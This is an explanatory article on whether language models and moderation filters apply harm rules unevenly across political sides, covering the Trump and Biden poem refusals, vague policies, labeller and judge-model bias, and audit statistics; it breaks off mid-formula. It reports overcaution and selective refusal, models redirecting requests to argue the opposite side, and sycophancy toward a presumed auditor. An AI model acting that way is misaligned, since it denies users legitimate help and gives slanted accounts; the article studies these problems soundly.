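# Do Language Models Apply Harm Rules Evenly Across Political Viewpoints?

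## What does it mean to apply a harm rule selectively?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, refuse some requests. Developers train them to do this and often add separate software that checks their input and output. Many of these safeguards follow harm rules, which prohibit hateful, harassing or dangerous content. A safeguard applies a harm rule selectively when it blocks a request about one party, group or government but allows an equivalent request about another.

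In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and, separately, to criticise Christianity. They class Islam as a left-coded subject in political debate and Christianity as a right-coded one. On Islam, the model answered, "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion", and offered a narrower critique of particular doctrines, laws and movements. On Christianity, it listed ten charges, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism, with some qualifications at the end. The model's stated reason for refusing applied to "any religion", but it refused only the request about Islam.

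Even treatment would have meant declining both requests or answering both. People can reasonably argue about which policy is better, but neither favours a side.

### Where harm rules act

Developers can build a harm rule into a model through training. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how this worked for ChatGPT. Human reviewers rated possible responses under OpenAI's guidelines, and the model generalised from those ratings to requests that nobody had foreseen. The user sees the result as a refusal, a response in which the model declines all or part of the request.

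A harm rule can also be applied outside the model by a moderation filter, a separate classifier that scores text for categories such as hate or harassment. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers who use its filter, lists thirteen categories. For each one, the filter returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the text or image belongs in that category. It flags a violation when the score is above a threshold. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. A filter can be uneven even when the threshold is the same for everyone, because two equally harsh insults may receive different scores if they name different groups, and only one may exceed the threshold.

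A flag does not necessarily block content. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. In the ChatGPT app, however, the filter does seem to block responses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that users there see a response only if the model writes it and the filter does not flag it. OpenAI also uses classifiers, blocklists and human reviewers to police accounts, with penalties from a warning to loss of access, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

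A filter can flag material that a model will still write about. In their chapter of *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned news headlines into opinion questions and put them to four models. Twenty-one of the questions, 16 of them on LGBT topics, came from headlines that OpenAI's filter had flagged for harassment. All four models, including OpenAI's, wrote the requested content anyway. An audit of a filter therefore cannot replace an audit of a chatbot, or vice versa.

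### Broad and narrow rules

Some rules require little judgment. For example, to apply the rule "no incitement to violence against a named person", a reader checks whether the text names someone and whether it urges violence against them. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican in the text doesn't change either answer.

Words such as "harmful", "hateful" and "divisive" are broad harm terms, meaning words in a policy or training principle that do not by themselves settle which content they cover. For instance, the harassment category in OpenAI's filter covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which leaves open what makes language harassing. OpenAI defines its hate category more narrowly, using a list of characteristics that includes race, religion and nationality. Hateful content about anyone else, such as chess players, counts as harassment.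 Political affiliation is not on the list, so contempt for a party's voters falls under the looser harassment category.

Company policies have had the same weakness. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), a review of the rules for six chatbots by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, found the hate-speech policies "excessively vague", partly because they gave too little information about whom they protected.

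To apply a broad term like "divisive", a reader has to decide which politicians are divisive, and this is already a political question. A careful reader might still apply the term quite evenly. Models and reviewers can misapply a narrow rule too, but the mistake is much easier to point to.

### Four kinds of unequal treatment

The most familiar kind of inequality concerns the target, the person or group that a text is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for malicious requests and filled each with 41 demographic groups in turn. In one pair, the model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates among nationalities in every model tested, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Because all these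 requests were abusive, the models were wrong to answer any of them. Selective application can deny one side help with a legitimate task, and it can also leave one group less protected from abuse.

Viewpoint, the position a user asks the model to express or support, is separate from the target. A poem praising a president and a poem mocking him have the same target and opposite viewpoints, and a model might write only one of them. An early test by The Future of Free Speech found such a case, in which chatbots were unwilling to write Facebook posts arguing against the participation of transgender women in women's sports.

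A model may also treat the same request differently depending on who makes it. Researchers usually study this by adding a persona, an invented description of the user, to the prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used short biographies. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 29.7% of the prompts that contained a biography, and its refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the persona's race and by 13 with the persona's ideology.

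Governments are also targets, but they belong in a separate category because they can make laws about what others say of them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether chatbots' output reflects national bans on criticising leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. If that result holds up, a law can affect what people read in countries where it doesn't apply.

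### Refusal, redirection and flagging

Refusals are the easiest form of unequal treatment to notice, but some responses are hard to classify as refusals or compliance. When asked for an essay on why Canadians should not hold significant roles in technology firms, one model in the study by Khorramrouz and Levy opened with a disclaimer about stereotypes and then made the case, which they call a partial refusal. An auditor who counts such responses as refusals will report a higher refusal rate than one who counts them as compliance.

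Redirection is harder to see than refusal. The model responds with something other than what was requested, such as an argument for the opposite side. Greene and Shapiro asked four models to write social media posts on both sides of 264 questions, and none refused. But when asked to argue "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. For example, when asked to argue against preserving $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, DeepSeek's model called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

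GPT-4o sorted the posts into "yes" and "no" and agreed with human coders in 89% of cases, so some of the 22% may be error. Error probably doesn't explain most of it, since the same procedure found only 3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Not all redirection is political. DeepSeek's model also declined to argue against safety at public events and wrote a post in favour of it instead. Redirection is selective when it happens to one side's requests but not the other's.

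A filter does the flagging, and the user may never learn of it. The filter can flag text regardless of who or what wrote it, including a user's own message before any model has responded.

None of these terms captures subtler differences, such as when a model complies with two opposing requests but puts far more work into one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of a model writing three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic therefore scores even-handedness separately from refusals, and concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

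### Opinions and excessive caution

People often confuse selective application with a model's political opinions. Tests of opinion usually force the model to choose between fixed answers. In April 2023, Brookings' *The politics of AI* had ChatGPT respond to a series of statements with only "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT supported the claim that access to abortion should be a woman's right, and gave left-leaning answers on several other issues. These answers show the positions ChatGPT took under that instruction, but not whether it would have helped an opponent of abortion draft a speech.

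A model can profess neutrality and still treat two sides unequally. When the same researchers asked whether Biden was a good president and whether Trump had been one, both answers opened by professing neutrality, but only the answer about Biden went on to list "notable accomplishments". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores "personal political expression" separately from "political refusals". Phan and colleagues use pets to illustrate the difference between dislike and bias. Someone who hates cats is not biased against cats in particular if they dislike all animals equally. A lean in a model's opinions might well make uneven refusals more likely, but an opinion quiz does not test that hypothesis.

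Selective application is also often confused with refusing too much on every side, which may be frustrating or bad policy but does not favour a party. In 2024 Google restricted what Gemini would say about elections. Asked about the contest between Biden and Trump, the chatbot replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested a Google search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). More recently, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer.

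A model applies a harm rule selectively when it declines requests from one political side more often than from the other, whatever its overall refusal rate. A model that declines 40 of every 100 requests from each side is overcautious but applies the rule evenly. One that declines 2 of every 100 from the left and 12 of every 100 from the right is selective, even though it is far more helpful to both sides. A developer who looked only at the difference in refusal rates could eliminate it by making the model refuse everyone, which is why Phan and colleagues score helpfulness alongside balance.

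### The Biden and Trump poems

The question drew wide public attention in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. On 31 January, Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-rating company AllSides, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Donald Trump and another admiring Joe Biden. It wrote only the one about Biden. The fact-checking site Snopes published the same result that day. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported that a tweet showing a similar pair of responses drew 29 million views. Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern".

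ChatGPT gave different users different reasons for refusing. *Biased AI?* (Brechter, AllSides) quotes a refusal to glorify people associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". A user in *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, received a refusal that mentioned hate speech and "divisive or harmful actions". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023, USA Today) records a refusal to produce anything "partisan, biased or political in nature", and *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* (Fox Business) reports one on the grounds that the chatbot had no personal opinions.

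Some of these are harm rules and others are neutrality rules. A neutrality rule would also exclude a poem admiring Biden. Brechter argued that "divisive and controversial" could describe either man, since classified documents found at Biden's home and offices were then under investigation. He allowed that a refusal on the narrower ground of the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 might have distinguished them, because Biden was not linked to anything comparable.

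A model's stated reason for a refusal may not be the actual cause, so it should not be given too much weight. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia articles, the model cited length in 103 of its 166 first-round refusals, although it repeated many longer texts.

People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never created a rule or training to avoid discussion of Trump. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "shortcomings around bias" and said more neutral defaults would take time. Two weeks after Brechter's test, OpenAI stated that its guidelines forbade reviewers to favour any political group, and that any biases that still emerged were "bugs, not features".

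The refusal was also less consistent than the headlines suggested. Some users got a Trump poem by rewording the request slightly, as The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* noted. Researchers at Brookings reproduced the refusal in mid-April 2023 but got a poem when they tried again in early May.

A model can write a poem about one person and refuse the same request about another purely by chance. If it refuses a borderline poem half the time, whoever the subject is, then trying two names once each will produce one poem and one refusal in half of all attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave real models identical prompts and found that 5% to 12% of the prompts flipped between refusal and compliance even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. At temperature 1, 12% to 24% flipped. Some of the flips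 came from errors by the model that labelled the responses.

Chance probably doesn't explain the Trump refusals, since several people reproduced them over more than two months. But repeating one pair of prompts cannot show why the responses differed. ChatGPT may have been treating Republicans worse than Democrats, or it may have been reacting to Trump in particular, who is the subject of an unusual amount of vitriol online. One participant in the forum thread suspected the latter and guessed that ChatGPT would readily praise Reagan or Nixon. A test that could distinguish these explanations would need many pairs, with many names and issues on each side, and several runs of each pair.

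## How can a vague rule become an uneven one?

A policy against "divisive" content names no party, but people and models have to interpret it several times before it affects a user. A company writes the policy and turns it into instructions for labellers, who mark examples as acceptable or not. Developers train a filter or a chatbot on those examples. They often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. At every stage somebody has to decide what "divisive" covers, and that decision can favour one side even if nobody writes the preference down.

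### What the written policies leave open

Usage policies are the rules that companies publish for their users. In mid-2025, Google's policy prohibited "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities", and DeepSeek's prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". Anthropic's policy was more detailed and barred the promotion of discrimination based on race, religion and several other attributes, but the list ended with "any other identifying trait". The policy doesn't settle whether being a Republican is an identifying trait, so whoever applies it must decide.

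Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected this wording for *That Violates My Policies*, their October 2025 review of eight companies. It followed a 2024 review by The Future of Free Speech that had linked vague rules to undue restrictions on speech. The 2025 review used a more explicit test of clarity, adapted from a UN special rapporteur's advice to internet companies. A clear hate-speech policy had to specify whom it protects, what harm justifies the restriction, what kind of content it bans, and which users it exempts, such as journalists reporting on hate speech.

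No company met all four requirements. None gave more than a vague reason for its restrictions, and none had an adequate exemption, although Google mentioned possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Only Mistral gave a closed list of protected characteristics, but its terms of service contain a similar list that ends with "etc." The reviewers were generous in judging the type of content, and passed Anthropic, Meta and Mistral on that requirement. They also scored each company's terms and policies as a whole, and how readily its model answered 64 contentious but lawful prompts.

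| Company | Specifies whom it protects | Specifies the type of hate | Terms and policies (out of 16) | Answering prompts (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No hate-speech policy | No hate-speech policy | 11 | 16.0 |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | 7 | 11.7 |
| OpenAI | No | No | 4 | 12.8 |
| Google | No | No | 4 | 14.6 |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | 4 | 15.2 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 3 | 12.8 |
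| Alibaba | No | No | 2 | 8.5 |

The last two columns are only loosely related, so they give little support to the idea that vague policies make models restrictive. Anthropic had the second-best score for its policies and the second-worst for answering prompts, while Google's and Meta's models answered more than 90% of the prompts despite poor policy scores. The sample is only eight companies, and neither column measures evenness. Still, a published policy seems to be a poor guide to what a model will do, perhaps because it is written for users, while developers train models on other documents.

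Anthropic has published some of the wording it uses in training. Since early 2024, it has rewarded Claude for responses that fit a set of "character traits", statements written in Claude's own voice. In one, Claude disavows rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views, sow division", or serve as propaganda. Almost any forceful speech about abortion divides people. A labeller who sees one position as the ordinary one may find only speeches for the other side divisive, and so reward the model for declining only those.

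Other traits on Anthropic's list encourage evenness more directly. One is that Claude should answer in such a way that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. By contrast, whether "sow division" is applied evenly depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

### The people who label examples

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built its moderation filter. They found that imprecise instructions "force annotators to rely on their subjective judgment", which produces inconsistent labels. The team therefore held regular sessions on borderline cases and added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

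Harassment was already a looser category than hate in 2022. The published definition of hate has four levels, from threats of violence down to neutral mentions of a group. The definition of harassment is one sentence, covering content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life". The filter also detected harassment worst of the five main categories on OpenAI's public test data. Harassment scored 0.62 and hate 0.80 on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Harassment was more common than hate in random samples of OpenAI's traffic, so a shortage of examples isn't an obvious explanation. The loose definition may be part of the reason, though harassment could simply be harder to recognise from a single text.

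Inconsistent labels become slanted when labellers of different politics interpret a vague rule differently and one political group supplies most of the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether politics affects interpretation. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. The researchers did not define either term because they wanted the participants' own perceptions.

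In the first study, the more conservative participants were, the less racist they rated anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). But conservatives rated posts with swearing as more offensive (0.17). In the second study, they also rated posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters often wrongly flag, as both more racist and more offensive. Whether conservatives gave higher or lower ratings therefore depended on the content.

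A correlation of −0.44 means that politics accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so raters with similar politics still disagreed a good deal. The posts concerned race, dialect and swearing, not political parties. The study also had no group of raters with a precise definition, so we can't tell from it how much a definition would have helped. Sap and colleagues point out that many other datasets used detailed definitions, and that researchers still found bias against African American English in some of them.

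The effect on a filter depends on the mix of labellers. Suppose that liberal labellers flag 70% of insults to Democrats and 50% of equally harsh insults to Republicans, and that conservative labellers do the reverse. An evenly split pool flags 60% of each, so the disagreement is only noise. If four in five labellers are liberal, the pool applies the same rule but flags 66% of the insults to Democrats and 54% of those to Republicans.

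Politically lopsided pools of labellers are common enough to matter in practice. Participants in the larger of the two studies were 59% liberal and 29% conservative, even though the researchers had recruited for political diversity. Some creators of hate-speech datasets have deliberately chosen labellers with liberal views. Majority voting can worsen the imbalance, because it discards the minority's reading of each post. Markov and colleagues raise this concern about marginalised groups, but it applies equally to an outnumbered political side.

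The resulting slant is not necessarily left-wing. In a pilot test, Sap and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity filter. For anti-Black posts, the filter's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

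### What a filter learns from the labels

A conventional filter scores a text using word patterns it learned from labelled examples, rather than by applying the policy directly, and some of those patterns are accidental. An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. It could also flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were labelled hateful. Those labels may all have been correct. A filter can therefore treat a group unequally even when the rule is clear and the labellers aren't partisan.

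To counter this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "X is selfish" and "X is narrow-minded". They replaced X with a group, such as Latinos, to make a hateful example, or with an object, such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. From these examples, the filter learns that an insult combined with the name of a group is hateful, though neither is hateful alone. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the filter's average score for detecting hate in OpenAI's traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, on the same measure as before.

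Because the templates compare groups with objects rather than with each other, they can stop the filter from flagging a complaint about black cats, but they do not test whether an insult to one religion scores the same as an insult to another. The paper's examples are also demographic, not political. Bias remained after the fix, and the team reported that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

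In a 2022 opinion piece for UnHerd, Brian Chau treated the templates as evidence of political bias in OpenAI's policies. He cited survey data in which Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than people elsewhere do, and predicted that the filter would classify such findings as hate. OpenAI's published categories exempt neutral statements about a group, so they don't support this reading. The filter might still flag the findings by mistake, as it did with "all immigrants", but Chau didn't test his prediction.

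Chau found no overt partisans among the paper's authors. He blamed outside pressure, especially discrimination law, which gives companies a reason to think in terms of protected classes. This part of his argument is stronger, because someone had to decide which groups could take the place of X.

### Model labellers and system prompts

Models now do much of the labelling. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a judge model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then train the chatbot to produce the kind of response the judge picks. If the principle is broad, the choice depends more on how the judge interprets it.

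*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge model's political outlook can change its verdicts. The University of Queensland team had six open models adopt 200,000 invented personas and answer a 62-question political quiz as each one. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme results and had the model classify hateful texts or memes as each one.

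Adding a persona hardly changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B classified 80.8% of texts correctly without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. Differences appeared when the researchers separated the results by political target, using 688 Reddit posts labelled in a dataset as hateful towards political groups. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 64.9% of the attacks on Democrats with left-wing personas and 49.0% with right-wing ones. It flagged 55.5% of the attacks on Republicans with left-wing personas and 68.0% with right-wing ones.

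Qwen2.5-32B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas instead flagged more attacks on every group, including Republicans. The study tested only three text models from two families, too few to establish that larger models are generally more partisan.

In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), lead researcher Gianluca Demartini describes "an underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives". The researchers instructed models to play extreme characters and found that a model can set a different threshold for what counts as harmful when only its assigned outlook changes. This shows that such a lean is possible, but not that models have one by default. A lean acquired in training might well have the same effect.

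Ordinary system prompts contain broad terms too. As of November 2025, the prompt for Claude's own app included instructions to give the best case for "most viewpoints" on request and to prefer neutral wording to "politically-loaded terminology". Claude must work out which viewpoints fall outside "most" and which words are loaded. Both "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" sound loaded to some people. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, but did not report the effect of individual phrases. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it different instructions, so the same model might be even-handed in one product and not in another.

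### Does vagueness itself cause the difference?

An experimenter could test whether vagueness makes a rule uneven by keeping the model fixed, varying how specific the rule is, and comparing how the model treats matched requests from each political side. Several experiments do part of this.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained some Anthropic models on principles that targeted specific problems, such as a stated desire for power, and others on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Crowdworkers who compared the resulting chatbots judged the one trained on the general principle almost as harmless as one trained on principles about particular harms. A vague rule therefore need not make a model worse overall, though the specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

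Kundu and colleagues also warned that a very short constitution leaves "important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, argues that a model will interpret "good for humanity" according to its training data and may favour the perspectives best represented there, and that developers may struggle to notice this before release. A vague rule could plausibly lead to political bias in this way, but the main comparisons in Kundu and colleagues' experiment concerned harmlessness, helpfulness and traits such as power-seeking, not opposing political requests.

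In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about wording. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one judge dissented in over 85% of them.

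The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who give each verdict. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. In bits, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. The researchers then told the judges how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no guidance. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgements more consistent.

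These results support the part of the causal claim that says clearer rules and instructions make verdicts more consistent when the models are held fixed. They don't show that vague rules cause political bias, because entropy measures only how much the judges disagree. If all five judges condemned every insult to Democrats and allowed every equivalent insult to Republicans, the entropy would be 0 despite the completely one-sided treatment. A rule could also produce constant disagreement that favours neither party. Vagueness makes it possible for a judge to favour one party, but something else must cause the preference.

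Longer documents also leave room for judgement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that forced models to choose between two legitimate values. They checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave. All five models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most from one another, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions between principles, which more detail alone would not fix.

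Three models judged compliance, including one of the five being tested, and any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a vague version of the specification with a precise one, so their results show where it is ambiguous but not the effect of removing the ambiguity.

None of these experiments tested whether a more specific rule narrows a refusal gap between left and right. The claim that vagueness causes political asymmetry is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from separate findings about inconsistent rules and partisan judges.

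### Other explanations

The lean may come from a model's training text. Civelli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, which found that models acquire political leanings from this text and that these leanings lead them to treat identity groups unequally in later tasks. David Rozado, a researcher who has also audited OpenAI's filter, similarly guessed that ChatGPT's training data overrepresented "establishment sources of information", according to UnHerd. If so, a broad rule gives an existing lean one more way to affect the model's output, and a narrower rule would remove only that one.

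Deliberate policy can also produce unequal treatment. The models from Alibaba and DeepSeek came last in the 2025 ranking of chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues attribute this to state control of AI content in China. Chinese rules require models to align with "socialist core values", according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025). That phrase is as broad as "harmful", but the government has set its political direction, so a more precise version could be just as one-sided.

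Models may also reproduce distinctions that people already make. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, but does not mention political hatred. A filter that protects Muslims more strictly than Republicans may be following the same distinction. Everyday usage can also make a filter uneven, because the name of a frequently abused group often appears in hateful text and the filter may come to treat the name itself as evidence of hate. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that harmless text about such groups can be wrongly flagged disproportionately often.

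These explanations predict different things. If vagueness matters most, a narrower rule should shrink the gap even if nothing else changes. If the training text matters most, some of the gap should persist under a narrow rule and also appear in models without safety training. If the gap results from deliberate policy, it should change when the company's instructions or the relevant law changes.

Outsiders can test some of these predictions on open models, but they lack most of the material needed to test them on commercial chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the eight companies meaningfully disclosed its training data, and that developers rarely publish the criteria human raters use to judge a response "helpful" or "harmful".

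## How do researchers measure the difference?

Outsiders can send a commercial model requests and count how many it refuses. To measure whether it applies harm rules unevenly, they need requests or texts that differ in political side but are otherwise as similar as possible. They get these by changing a name in a fixed sentence, writing requests for opposite sides of an argument, or collecting text that people have already written.

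### Swapping the target

In a target swap, the auditor takes a fixed request with a blank in it, fills the blank with each group, party or country in turn, and compares how often the model refuses. Khorramrouz and Levy filled in their templates this way. The rest of the request stays the same, so any consistent difference in refusal rates must be caused by the name.

However, the model may be reacting to whether the request's premise is true rather than to the name's politics. For example, "explain why most [party] voters want stricter gun laws" has a false premise with "Republican" in the blank but not with "Democratic".

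Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Poli-Bias* even though they tightly controlled their prompts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law at another's expense, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. Every scenario takes place in the same future year, in towns with generic names such as "Eastville". Yet Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs that involved real rivals. The stated facts were identical in both versions, but one version may have seemed less plausible. If a model rejects the premise that a particular country would invade its neighbour, the cause could be bias or historical knowledge.

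Controls can separate some of these explanations. Abboud and colleagues also used invented countries (Estrygon and Barataria) and real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. They scored each pair of responses for unequal treatment from 0 to 15. As a baseline, they reworded the opening sentence of the prompt without swapping the countries. This alone produced substantial inconsistency, which an audit without a baseline would have counted as bias. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the baseline for rivals and 0.57 for the controls.

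A swap can also change two things at once. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) had a user from one country ask for help taking power from someone in another, then reversed the nationalities. This changes both who asks and who loses power, so they had to estimate the two effects separately. They also swapped pairs of neutral countries, where a sound method should find no consistent preference, and found none beyond chance.

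### Opposing viewpoints

To test whether a model will help both sides of an argument, an auditor has to change the position. Paired prompts do this while keeping the task and topic fixed, for example by requesting one persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. Anthropic's test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks range from formal essays to funny stories, which is useful because a model may argue both sides of an issue but joke about only one.

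The positions themselves can't be held constant, because one side may have better evidence, or its usual arguments may come closer to breaking a harm rule. The auditor also has to decide which positions count as opposites. The opposite of "abortion should be legal throughout pregnancy" could be a ban from conception or a ban after 15 weeks, and a model may well treat the two differently. OpenAI found that emotionally charged prompts were more likely to elicit bias, so comparing an angry request with a calm one partly measures the model's response to anger.

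A request may also give clues about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models' answers moved noticeably to the right when the models were told the questioner was a conservative Republican, but barely moved to the left for a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models already answer as if an auditor leans left. If a request to defend gun rights works as a similar clue, a viewpoint pair cannot fully separate the effect of the position from the effect of the user's presumed politics.

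The result also depends on which topics the test includes and how it weights them. Anthropic's topics are mainly American. It weighted every pair equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

### Replaying existing text

Auditors of moderation filters often run existing text through the filter instead of using prompts. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues ran seven datasets, including user comments and film and television material, through five commercial filters. They had tagged each text with the identity groups it concerned. A similar method works on chatbots. Dai and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia articles.

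Replaying real texts is more realistic than using a template such as "X is selfish". It works well for comparing filters, or versions of one filter, because each receives the same text. It is much weaker for comparing groups, because real texts about Muslims and Christians differ in subject, length and style, and any of these could affect the score.

A group that attracts more abuse will also have more text that a filter ought to flag. Proebsting and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only acceptable text, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Age ratings such as PG-13 provide a standard for films, while political insults have no equivalent.

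### Calculating the gap

The refusal gap is one side's refusal rate minus the other's, and the refusal ratio is one rate divided by the other.

A filter's flag rate is the share of texts that it marks as violating, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly marks. Proebsting and colleagues write the false positive rate for group *i* as P(flagged | acceptable, group *i*), the probability that the filter flags an acceptable text about that group. They then divide this rate by the false positive rate for the whole dataset. A result of 2 means that the filter flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text overall.

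Here is an invented example for a chatbot. An auditor sends it 200 pairs of requests, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and gets these results:

| | Answers the right-leaning request | Refuses the right-leaning request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the left-leaning request | 150 | 30 |
| Refuses the left-leaning request | 10 | 10 |

The chatbot refused 20 of the left-leaning requests, or 10%, and 40 of the right-leaning ones, or 20%. The refusal gap is 10 percentage points and the refusal ratio is 2.

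The two measures can give different impressions. Rates of 1% and 2% also have a ratio of 2, but a gap of only one point. Rates of 50% and 60% have a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 1.2. Proebsting and colleagues prefer ratios because they reveal disparities between small rates. But a ratio also depends on what the auditor counts. The chatbot in the example answered 90% of one side's requests and 80% of the other's, a ratio of only 1.125. Reporting both underlying rates is safest.

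To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The test uses only the 40 discordant pairs, in which the chatbot refused one request and answered the other. It ignores the 160 pairs that the chatbot treated alike because they don't affect the gap. Refusing both requests adds one refusal to each side, and answering both adds none to either.

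If the chatbot had no preference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 20 on each side. The actual split is 30 to 10. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If there were no preference, a statistic of 10 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

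The other 160 pairs don't show which side the chatbot favours, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the auditor added 1,000 bland pairs and the chatbot answered both requests in each, the statistic would still be 10, but the gap would fall below 2 points. A model can therefore look more even when an audit includes many requests that no model would refuse.

Martorell and colleagues avoid this by dividing the difference by only the number of discordant pairs. In the invented example, this gives (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their measure has the opposite weakness, since a model with only four discordant pairs in a set of 10,000, split 3 to 1, would also score 0.5.

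### Repeated prompts

Suppose the auditor runs each of the 200 pairs ten times, gets the same responses every time, and enters the results as 2,000 pairs. McNemar's statistic rises from 10 to 100, even though the auditor has learned nothing about how the chatbot treats any other request.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the mathematics. If an auditor asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score is

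(Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*) / *n*

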